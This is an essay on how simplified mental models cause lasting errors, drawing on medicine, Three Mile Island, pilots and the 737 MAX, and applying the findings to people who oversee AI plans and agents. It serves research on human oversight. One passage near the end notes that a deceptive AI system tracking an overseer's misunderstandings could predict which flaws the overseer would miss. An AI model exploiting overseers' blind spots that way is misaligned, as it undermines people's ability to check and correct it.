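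It would also take a lot of teaching time. Feltovich and colleagues accept that schools can't teach every concept this way, and suggest reserving the approach for a small number that are both important and hard to understand. They would change the tests too, so that students have to explain and apply those concepts and can't pass by recalling them. For heart failure, a school could use the earlier comparison between an athlete's enlarged heart and a failing one.

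## Do people who supervise machines show the same errors?

Engineers choose how a machine works and what its users can see, so they could in principle make it easier to understand than the heart, which nobody designed. But engineers oversimplify too, as Feltovich and colleagues argued in *Keeping it too simple*. For example, an engineer might assume that a design principle that worked in one workplace will work the same way in every other. The paper also assumed, rather than found, that engineers would use knowledge shields when shown evidence of such a mistake.

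An incident in an operating theatre shows how a device's design can leave its users with too simple a picture of how it works. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes physicians who used a pump to give a heart patient a drug that lowers blood pressure. When the pressure fell too far, they switched the pump off, but the drug kept flowing because of how the tubing was set up. Seeing that the pump was off, the physicians looked elsewhere for the cause. The pump's alarms had also suggested that no drug was flowing, when it was flowing too fast for the sensor to count separate drops.

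The physicians treated the low pressure correctly, and the patient came to no harm. They wrongly believed that "off" meant "no drug" for this machine, but its displays strongly supported that belief.

### Telling a wrong model from other problems

Supervisors can miss a problem for different reasons that look alike to an observer. They may have a wrong model of the machine, or they may never have learned the fact they need. They may know the fact but fail to think of it in time, which psychologists call inert knowledge. They may also trust the machine too much to check it, or be looking at something else. The difference matters because a text that refutes a misconception won't help someone whose attention was elsewhere.

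Woods and colleagues describe a case that fits several of these explanations. An anaesthetist was looking after a patient with heart failure who needed surgery to remove a blood clot from an arm. The anaesthetist treated the patient's high blood pressure and low oxygen one at a time, but missed that very high blood sugar and a diuretic had left too little fluid in the blood vessels. Heart failure usually goes with too much fluid, so the anaesthetist may have had a wrong model of how these conditions interact. But the anaesthetist could explain the connection afterwards, which suggests inert knowledge. The low oxygen may also have taken up too much attention. Woods and colleagues say investigators rarely have the data to decide between such explanations.

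Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, offer a partial test. They define fixation as keeping a wrong assessment over time and passing up opportunities to revise it. If there was no such opportunity, a lack of knowledge could explain the error just as well. They also warn that people who know how an accident ended tend to overestimate what those involved could have known, so an opportunity may look more obvious afterwards than it did at the time.

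The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which Woods and Cook mention, seems to pass this test. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators used the water level in a connected tank to judge how much water was in the reactor. The two normally rise and fall together, and the operators' training had stressed the danger of letting the tank fill up. But the stuck valve was at the top of the tank, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water, and the operators cut back the emergency water supply. They misread the situation for more than two hours, despite low pressure and other signs of a leak. Then a supervisor who had just arrived suspected the valve, and the crew closed off the leak.

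This is probably the clearest case of a taught simplification causing a lasting error in people who supervise a machine. The operators' actions followed directly from the rule they had learned, and they had repeated chances to question it. Even here, the rule was not the only cause, because the operators also misread a control panel light. It went out when the control system signalled the valve to close, and they took this to mean that the valve had closed.

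### What pilots know about flight automation

Studies of airline pilots provide better evidence than single accidents because researchers can ask many pilots the same question and compare their answers with how the system works. A modern airliner's flight management system can follow a whole route, switching between modes that control speed, direction and altitude in different ways.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, surveyed Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 45% agreed that they still didn't understand some modes and features of the system, and 39% disagreed. Only about 15% of the pilots who received the survey returned it, and those who had had problems may have been more likely to reply.

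Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in aircraft with this kind of automation, and six were finishing their training on it. Just before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, an automatic throttle pushes the engines towards take-off power, so if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, the levers move forward again.

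Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. With so few pilots, the true rate among similar pilots could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. According to Sarter and Woods, 13 of them didn't understand how the throttle behaves during take-off, while three knew but failed to apply it. One of the four who gave the right answer was following what they thought was standard procedure, without knowing the reason for it. The pilots only described what they would do, and some might have held the levers back in a real emergency. Still, most of these errors seem to come from missing knowledge, and some from inert knowledge.

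Another question revealed mistaken beliefs. Near the end of a flight, an approach mode steers the aircraft along two radio beams down to the runway. The researchers asked the pilots how they would leave this mode if a controller suddenly told them to turn away. Six of the 20 thought they could cancel it by pressing its button again, and five expected it to switch off if they chose another mode for controlling height. Both methods work in other situations, but neither works once the aircraft has locked on to both beams. These pilots applied a usually correct rule where it fails, much as the medical students applied the skeletal muscle curve to the heart. Seven other pilots knew no method.

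The pilots also tended to think of the system's two sets of controls as separate systems. One is a keyboard for programming the route, and the other is a panel for immediate targets such as a new altitude. In fact the two interact, because the aircraft won't begin certain descents until the pilot sets a lower altitude on the panel. Eight of the 20 pilots switched on the approach mode without doing this and were surprised when it didn't descend.

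This fits the most general form of reductive bias, in which people treat interacting parts as independent. But Sarter and Woods point out that the two feel very different to use. The panel responds to one command at a time, whereas the programmed route can set off a sequence of changes. Thinking of the two sets of controls separately may work well enough on most flights.

Experience reduced slips more than it improved understanding. Five of the six new pilots forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering its targets, compared with two of the 14 experienced ones. Sarter and Woods found major differences between the groups on only three of the other tasks. Some pilots had not realised there were gaps in their knowledge, including one who said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

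The pilots also had problems with attention. When the researchers simulated the loss of one of the radio beams, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The beam's indicator had disappeared, and people are slow to notice when something is missing. A better mental model might have helped these pilots understand the failure, but a clear warning would probably have helped them more.

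### How practice can simplify a correct model

Javaux (2002), in *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems*, explains how pilots could develop an oversimplified model without being taught one. Suppose the automation changes mode only when two conditions are met, and the second is met on 99 flights out of 100. In 300 flights, a pilot will see only about three on which the first condition isn't enough. Even a pilot who learned the full rule in training may gradually forget the second condition, because it so rarely makes a difference. Javaux also suggests that people merge similar rules and lose the details that distinguish them, which may be what happened with the approach mode button.

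Javaux tested this account on pilots' knowledge of the Airbus A340 autopilot. The results supported the prediction that pilots know less about situations they rarely encounter.

If Javaux is right, people can simplify a rule after learning it in full as well as before. A carefully chosen first lesson would not prevent this, and ordinary experience would make it worse. The errors would appear mostly in rare situations, which are often when a human supervisor is most needed. Pilots would need regular practice with the exceptions to remember the full rule.

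A larger study, *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises* by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, found that experience doesn't reliably produce understanding. The researchers asked airline pilots to explain events in which the automation had worked as designed but surprised the crew. They analysed answers from 178 pilots. All of them explained an event in which the aircraft failed to turn after take-off, and half of them explained each of the other events.

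| What the aircraft did | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|
| Flew past the radio beam to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude | 49% |
| Didn't turn when the pilot selected a new direction just after take-off | 48% |
| Didn't join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
| Missed the required altitudes on a programmed descent | 21% |

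Mauro and colleagues suggest that the first event was easiest because a pilot flying by hand would have the same difficulty. The next two have no clear equivalent in manual flying, and the last two depend on data and calculations that the pilot can't easily see. Programmed climbs and descents were also the most common source of trouble in Sarter and Woods's survey. Pilots may therefore understand automation partly by analogy with their own flying, and do worse where the analogy doesn't apply.

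The captains in the study reported an average of about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft and the first officers about 2,100, but flight experience was not related to the quality of their explanations. Pilots who reported more experience with automation did slightly worse, which fits Javaux's account but could easily be due to chance.

These percentages can't show how many pilots had a misconception, because Mauro and colleagues put implausible explanations, admissions of not knowing and blank answers in the same category.

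The way airlines train pilots makes gaps a likely explanation. Sarter and Woods watched instructors teach what they called "recipes" for standard tasks, and Mauro and colleagues also criticised training that covers only procedures. In a 2014 guide quoted in Air Facts' *On automation and airmanship* (2020), the Flight Safety Foundation complained that training put "button pushing" ahead of accurate mental models. The medical students had learned a simplified model of muscle, whereas many of the pilots had learned what to press and worked out the rest for themselves.

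Better training may be only part of the answer. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group's report to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made 29 findings and 18 recommendations, which covered equipment design as well as training. Mauro and colleagues propose teaching pilots what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. Such training leaves out most of the engineering, but pilots could add to it later without unlearning anything.

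### The Boeing 737 MAX and a function left out of the manual

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, false readings from a single sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing had added MCAS to adjust how the aircraft handled when its nose was at a steep angle to the airflow.

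Pilots with a simplified model of MCAS might have known only that the aircraft can push its own nose down when it senses a steep angle. The crew of the first flight, Lion Air 610, did not have even this much information, because Boeing's manuals and training materials for pilots did not describe MCAS. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 report that the omission made it harder for crews to respond. In 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that Boeing had asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing also wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training.

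The crew had never heard of MCAS, so they could not have had a misconception about it. But not knowing about it meant they could be misled by what they correctly knew about earlier 737s. On those aircraft, pulling back on the control column stops the electric motor from moving the tail in the nose-down direction. MCAS bypassed that cut-off, so a pilot who understood the older aircraft would expect pulling back to stop the movement, but on the MAX it did not.

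Recovery was still possible despite the omission. On the same aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault, switched off the motor and landed safely. Boeing had assumed that any crew would recognise the problem and do this. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's assessment had not considered all the other alerts that the same sensor failure could set off. Engineers who assess a failure separately from its side effects treat connected things as separate, as Feltovich and colleagues would predict. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep training short, so we can't tell from this case how much of the mistake came from a habit of simplifying.

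Before the second crash, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines which symptoms to look for and which procedure to follow. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 did switch off the motor that moves the tail, but then had trouble turning the tail by hand because the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressed hard against it. The flight data suggest that they switched the motor back on, and MCAS moved the tail again. The crew had the instructions, but at that point they needed to understand how speed would affect the manual controls.

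### Explanations of AI systems

In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people explanations of a program that recommends songs. The explanations differed in soundness (how accurately they described the program) and completeness (how much of it they covered). Completeness improved people's mental models more than soundness did, but very unsound explanations made people work harder and lose trust in the explanations.

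This result counts slightly against the view that a first model can safely leave things out as long as everything in it is true, because such a model is sound but incomplete. But the study was small, and people had little to lose from a badly chosen song. It also measured people's understanding soon after the explanation, so it couldn't show whether their errors would last.

More recent research suggests that an explanation can seem complete without helping people judge the system. In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues asked people to use a language model's explanations to estimate how likely its answers were to be correct. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

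People who review an AI agent's plans seem to have a similar problem. In a 2025 study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 248 people worked with an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out, on tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. They too easily trusted flawed plans that seemed plausible. In 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new way of showing people the steps an agent had taken. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy.

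These three studies are good evidence of overtrust, but they provide little evidence about misconceptions. Someone could approve a bad travel plan because they misunderstood how the agent books flights, or because the plan read well and they didn't check the dates. To tell which, the researchers would have had to ask people how they thought the agent worked and compare their answers with the mistakes they missed.

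### Expecting an AI to fail in the wrong places

A supervisor can do a good job without knowing how an AI system works, as long as they know when it tends to be wrong. Bansal and colleagues studied this in 2019 with a game in which people repeatedly decided whether to accept an AI's advice and could learn from experience when it made mistakes. People did better when the mistakes followed a simple, consistent pattern, such as always failing on one type of object. They did worse when the pattern depended on several features or when the AI failed only some of the time.

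In related work the same year, Bansal and colleagues showed that making an AI more accurate can make the person and the AI perform worse together if the new version makes mistakes in cases where people have learned to trust the old one. Like the 737 pilots who moved to the MAX, these people had an understanding that was right for the old version, and they erred because nobody told them what had changed rather than because they had oversimplified.

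People also bring their own expectations. In *Human Learning about AI*, presented in 2025, Dreyfuss and Raux found that people judge an AI as they would judge a person. If it fails at something people find easy, they conclude that it must be bad at harder things too. That conclusion is often sensible for a student, but an AI can fail a simple question and still do well on difficult ones.

This is the recent finding closest to the errors about hearts and circuits. People reason about the system by analogy to a human being and carry over a relationship that doesn't hold for the system. Like the belief that current gets used up, this error can arise without being taught, so an overseer could make it even after an accurate lesson on how the system works.

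### First impressions and long use

A person's first experiences with a system can affect how closely they check it later. In 2021, Nourani and colleagues asked people to check whether cooks in videos were following kitchen rules, with help from an AI tool that recognised what the cooks were doing. Some first saw cases the tool handled well, and others saw cases it handled badly first. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more errors.

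The people who made more errors had a more accurate idea of what the tool could do, so their errors don't seem to come from a wrong mental model of it. Those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated it, but they made fewer errors because they relied more on their own judgement. So an overseer who passes a test on an AI system's abilities may still check its work less carefully than someone who underrates it.

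A 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR shows how little a belief about AI can change with use. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. Beforehand, the developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%. The tasks with AI took 19% longer, but afterwards the developers still thought the tools had saved them 20%. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown can't be used to judge their effect now.

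The developers' belief was stable and wrong, but it doesn't clearly meet Woods and Cook's test for fixation. A developer who finishes a task with AI can't see how long the task would have taken without AI, so the developers had few opportunities to notice their mistake.

People who supervise AI agents change their habits as they gain experience. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of its coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they hadn't simply become less attentive. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in, much as pilots did when automation took over more of the flying. The figures don't show whether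 they interrupted at the right moments.

Delegating work to an AI can also leave supervisors with gaps in their knowledge. In an experiment published in 2026, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant later scored 50% on a test about the library, compared with 67% for those without one. The difference was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill reviewers of AI-written code particularly need.

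The best evidence that a wrong model of an AI system can harden comes from an older and much smaller study. In 2007, Tullio and colleagues followed eight office workers for six weeks as they used a system that predicted whether their managers could be interrupted. The workers gave up some of their mistaken ideas about what information the system used, but the overall structure of their mental models hardly changed, even though they had the system in front of them every day. Spiro's group similarly found that medical students could patch one part of a model and keep the rest. Eight people are too few to show how common this is, and six weeks is short compared with a medical course.

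## What the findings predict for overseers taught simplified models of AI plans

The pilots and office workers in those studies formed their mental models partly by using the systems, and nobody controlled what they learned first. None of the studies taught people different simplified models of the same plan and tested them months later. Any forecast for overseers is therefore an inference from theories developed mostly for medical students and schoolchildren.

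### Two generators and one fuel supply

Suppose an AI system proposes a plan to keep a hospital running through power cuts. The plan relies on two backup generators, each of which fails in 10% of power cuts. An engineer teaches the overseer to treat them as independent, so the chance that both fail is:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

But the generators share a fuel supply, which fails in 5% of power cuts. That accounts for half of each generator's failures. In the other 95% of power cuts, each generator fails for its own reasons, such as a flat starter battery, about 5.3% of the time. The chance that both fail is therefore:

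0.05 + (0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053) ≈ 0.053, or 5.3%

Over 1,000 power cuts, the hospital would lose all power about 53 times, but the overseer expected 10. The engineer gave the right failure rate for each generator, but left the overseer treating interacting parts as independent.

The error matters more when the overseer has to choose an improvement. Suppose the choice is between a third generator on the same fuel supply and a separate fuel supply for the second generator. The third generator would leave the risk at about 5.0%, while a separate supply that is just as reliable as the first, and fails independently of it, would reduce the risk to 1%. An overseer who assumes the generators fail independently will think the third generator cuts the risk from 1% to 0.1% and the separate supply makes no difference. Asking overseers to make this choice would reveal their mental model better than asking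 them to define independence.

### What each account forecasts

Suppose a second lesson explains the shared fuel supply correctly. If early simplifications harden, as Spiro, Feltovich and Coulson argue, many overseers will still underestimate the risk of both generators failing, and they will tend to make the same error because they started from the same model. They will also pass a recall test, since they can state the 10% figure and remember that the generators share fuel. If a log shows both generators failing on the same night, they may explain it away by saying that somebody forgot to order fuel. That could be true, but forgetting to order fuel is a shared cause of failure, which their model leaves out.

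Defenders of starting simple would expect the error only where the second lesson contradicts the first. The second lesson would have to correct "the generators fail independently" but could keep "each generator fails in 10% of power cuts." A compatible first lesson could add that the chance of both failing is between 0% and 10%, depending on what the generators share. This is simple and true, and it gives overseers a reason to ask what the generators share. A lesson that stopped at the 10% figure would be riskier, because overseers might multiply the two rates without being told to. White and Frederiksen's students similarly filled a gap in their lessons by inventing mechanisms for voltage.

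If an overseer's knowledge is fragmentary, they have no settled belief about the generators, and their verdict will depend on the wording of the question. "How likely are two machines to break down on the same night?" suggests a rare coincidence, whereas "What happens if the fuel runs out?" makes the problem obvious. The same overseer could approve a plan and later reject it after reading a different description. This would be a serious weakness if the AI system wrote the description, but asking the same questions about every plan might do a lot to correct it.

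If old ideas survive beside new ones, overseers will usually judge plans correctly when they have time but repeat the old error when they are in a hurry. An overseer with 40 plans to approve before the end of a shift might fall back on the intuition that two machines are much safer than one, and a lighter workload would help more than further training.

### Why a vote would not remove the error

An organisation might hope to catch such errors by having several people vote. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority vote is more reliable than one person's judgement if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong.

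Suppose 64% of reviewers hold an error, the same share as the medical students asked about heart failure. If an organisation draws its reviewers independently, a majority of three will be wrong about 70% of the time and a majority of nine about 81% of the time. At 46%, the low end of the plausible range for those students, a majority of nine would be wrong about 40% of the time. Voting helps with errors that fewer than half of the reviewers hold, but an organisation seldom knows in advance which errors those are.

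A better rule might be to stop the plan until someone answers every reviewer's objection. If reviewers err independently, all nine would hold the error only 1.8% of the time (0.64 to the ninth power). But the rule relies heavily on that independence. If they all attend one training session that leaves either all or none of them with the error, all nine will hold it 64% of the time. Reviewers who learned about the plan from different lessons should therefore be more useful than extra reviewers from the same one. The rule also lets one mistaken objection delay a good plan.

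### What people have learned from game-playing machines

Chess provides some of the most direct evidence on whether people can learn from a machine that outperforms them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They taught these concepts to four grandmasters, who tried puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

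| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster 1 | 0% | 42% |
| Grandmaster 2 | 33% | 58% |
| Grandmaster 3 | 25% | 42% |
| Grandmaster 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, which suggests that experts can learn ideas from a machine that they couldn't find in any textbook. But they still got more than half of the new puzzles wrong on average, and with only four players and no comparison group, practice or chance could explain part of the gain. The players did not pick up one concept, and familiar chess principles continued to influence them, as you would expect if old ideas survive. However, the study didn't test them under time pressure. It also taught them through examples, so it can't show how a simplified explanation would have affected them.

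A larger experiment suggests that people can learn a machine's strategy even when it goes against their intuitions. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had 1,155 people collect points by moving through a network. The best strategy required accepting early losses to reach much larger rewards. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered it. In 15 other groups, the first generation included three machine players that had found the strategy, and each later generation learned by watching and copying players from the one before.

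Nine of the 15 groups kept the strategy through every generation, long after the machines had gone. In each generation, about 30% to 50% of people mentioned accepting losses when they described how they played. But the strategy worked on every network, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would have noticed an exception, which the overseer of the generators has to do.

In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) tested what happens when events depart from a simplified plan. Thirty university students solved chess puzzles with no help, with a description from a chess manual, or with a language model's description of a chess engine's plan. The score was the estimated chance of winning from the final position, which would have been 0.722 with perfect play.

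| | No description | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent makes the engine's preferred replies | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| Opponent picks whichever of three replies the student handles worst | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |

Both kinds of description helped. The AI-written ones did better when the game went as expected and slightly worse when the opponent could depart from the plan, perhaps because they covered the main course of events well and the alternatives less well. These differences are small compared with the variation between students, so they may be due to chance. All four accounts would also predict some trouble when a summary leaves out what to do if things change, so the result doesn't favour any of them. It does show that trainers should test a summary on departures from the plan as well as on the plan itself.

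### When an AI system writes the simplification

Some overseers may learn about a plan only from an AI-written summary, and there is some evidence that such summaries drop important qualifications.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: replacing a quantity with a general statement, putting past results in the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, "the generators started in 45 of 50 tests" might become "the generators start reliably".

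The odds of finding such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries of medical articles as in summaries by human experts. For example, if one in five human summaries contained one, more than half of the AI summaries would. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies raised the odds by about 90% compared with a plain request. Claude models had the lowest rates.

The study counted any broadening of a claim, whether or not other evidence supported it, so some of these summaries may have been accurate. It also tested models from early 2025 or before, so its rates can't be applied to current ones. But *Generics in science communication* (2026) warns that chatbots may still summarize findings more broadly than the scientists behind them would accept.

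Newer models have trouble with a related task, explaining why one choice is better than another. In Press and Golubev (2026), *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, language models had to name features found in positions after an engine's best move but not after a weaker one. Press and Golubev then checked each feature on new positions, including near misses in which the player began with the best move but later threw away the advantage.

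One feature was that Black had a pawn on a particular square. It fitted the examples but also fitted a near miss, so it didn't explain the advantage. Each feature's score was its lowest accuracy on the three types of position. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 6.2%. Random answers would average about 35%. The models scored far lower because features that fitted the examples usually fitted the near misses too.

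Press and Golubev raised these scores to 29.6% and 20.5% by having the models first collect features that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones. Their test allowed only features that are either present or absent, so ordinary explanations might do better. But the test illustrates a danger for overseers, who may receive an explanation that fits every example they see and fails on a slightly different plan.

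Overseers may not be able to tell which explanation is better by reading them. Fifteen titled chess players preferred the new method's explanations in 60% of 232 choices, which is close enough to half that chance could explain it. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for 126 people who used AI-written plans to answer maths and trivia questions. The plans people preferred were only slightly more likely than the others to help them. People tended to like short plans, but shortness didn't predict usefulness. If companies train models on such preferences, overseers could get summaries that are more pleasant to read but no easier to judge correctly.

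Asking another AI system to check the summary may not solve this. In Cui and colleagues' harder test, a language model played better with the AI-written descriptions, while the students did better with the human-written ones. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes a model that plays at grandmaster level and explains its moves. Other language models rated its explanations as fluent and fairly coherent, but such ratings can't show whether a person would learn from the explanations.

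### AI systems that teach their users

An AI system might also help correct the overseer's model, because it can respond to the overseer's mistakes in a way a textbook can't. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes language models that keep track of what a user understands and teach the user through conversation. For example, a system could ask the overseer how much a third generator would help. If the overseer answered that it would cut the risk to 0.1%, the system could explain that the generators share a fuel supply.

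Kim and colleagues suggest testing users' understanding by asking them to make predictions about new cases. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets a similar standard, that people should be able to solve problems they couldn't solve before.

This is still a proposal, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge important limits. A conversation can leave things out, and models often can't identify the causes of their own behavior. They think other methods may be better when the stakes are high and a model might deceive people. A deceptive system that tracked the overseer's misunderstandings could also use them to predict which flaws the overseer would miss.

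Conversation doesn't always correct errors either. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) found that a language model corrected people's misconceptions about money when it was instructed to persuade them, but that a conversation without that aim could entrench the misconception. An AI system that merely discussed the generators with an overseer might therefore strengthen the belief that they are independent. Involving people in the planning doesn't guarantee good judgement either. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found that doing so failed to bring users' trust into line with how well an AI agent performed.

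### How an overseer's position differs from a student's

There may be no settled account of a new AI plan to compare with the overseer's, as there is for heart failure. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners about reviewing coding agents' plans. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's documents. Another said that some restrictions existed only "in someone's head". A reviewer who misses such a restriction may have no misconception, and a better lesson on the plan wouldn't help if the teacher didn't know about the restriction either.

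Five of the ten had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result. This can be reasonable, because an overseer may not need to understand a plan fully to judge it correctly. Suppose the hospital will accept a 10% chance of both generators failing. The overseer should approve the plan whether the true figure is 1% or 5.3%. If the limit is 0.5%, the overseer should reject it either way. Mistaking one figure for the other changes the verdict only when the limit is between them. Misconceptions could therefore be common among overseers and still affect only some of their decisions.

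Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use a similar idea to decide how much people at AI companies should understand. Independent auditors would question them, without AI help, about research that AI systems had largely carried out. A team would need to understand the design thoroughly and know the findings well, but wouldn't have to explain an AI model's inner workings beyond what the field knows. A team that failed would have to stop work on that project until it had fixed the problem.

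The proposal requires only that someone on the team understands each important aspect. That is practical for a large project, but one person could understand the generators and another the fuel supply without either connecting the two. If early errors become hard to correct, auditors would also have to ask about new cases, since a team could describe its own project fluently and still misunderstand it.

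The varied cases that cognitive flexibility theory recommends may be much easier to provide for overseers than for medical students, because an AI system can simulate thousands of power cuts, while a medical school can't produce patients on demand. A trainer should deliberately include cases where both generators fail, because an overseer who saw 20 random power cuts would have about a one-in-three chance of never seeing one. The simulation also has to include the shared fuel supply, or even thousands of cases will support the wrong model.

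### An experiment that would separate the forecasts

Researchers could test the forecasts on about 300 people who manage buildings or services but are not experts in reliability. They would randomly assign 100 to each of three first lessons on the generators:

- **Independent:** the generators fail independently, so both fail in 1% of power cuts.
- **Range:** both fail in somewhere between 0% and 10% of power cuts, depending on what they share.
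- **Full:** the generators share a fuel supply, so both fail in about 5.3% of power cuts.

With groups of this size, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 64% to 44%. A week later, everyone would receive the same full lesson. A month after that, they would review unfamiliar plans, such as one that keeps two copies of a hospital's records in the same building, or one that relies on two medicine suppliers who use the same port. Each plan would have a near-identical version without the shared weakness, so people couldn't do well by rejecting everything.

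Some descriptions would emphasize a plan's separate parts, and others would emphasize what those parts share. Some plans would also have a strict time limit. Time pressure makes most tasks harder, so the researchers would also need equally difficult plans with no tempting wrong answer. They would record which wrong answers participants gave and ask them to explain a log in which both parts of a plan had failed together.

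| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Early simplifications harden | The independent group keeps making the error, even with plenty of time, and explains away the log | The three groups make the error equally often |
| Starting simple is safe if nothing has to be withdrawn | The range group does at least as well as the full group | The range group makes the error as often as the independent group |
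| Knowledge is fragmentary | People in every group change their verdict with the wording | Most people give the same verdict whatever the wording |
| Old ideas survive | People do well with plenty of time but make the error when hurried | The time limit does no more harm on tempting plans than on the others |

The results might support more than one account. If the independent group made the error more often than the other groups, but only under time pressure, that would mean its members had kept a model from a single lesson alongside the correct one.

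Researchers should test overseers' recall separately from their judgement. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) did this with people who checked an AI agent's work. Those who saw a diagram of the workflow recalled 94% of the agent's major steps, significantly more than those who saw only a chat. The study separately measured whether people noticed mistakes, such as the agent treating a fictional place as a European one.

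The researchers also shouldn't let an AI judge decide whether a lesson worked. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) tested AI tutoring on mathematical misconceptions. An AI judge rated 81.3% of the tutoring scenarios successful, but the student solved a new problem in only 42.1% of them.

A second version of the experiment could compare first lessons written by engineers with first lessons written by an AI system. If people made more errors after the AI-written lessons, the researchers could check whether those errors matched what the lessons had left out.
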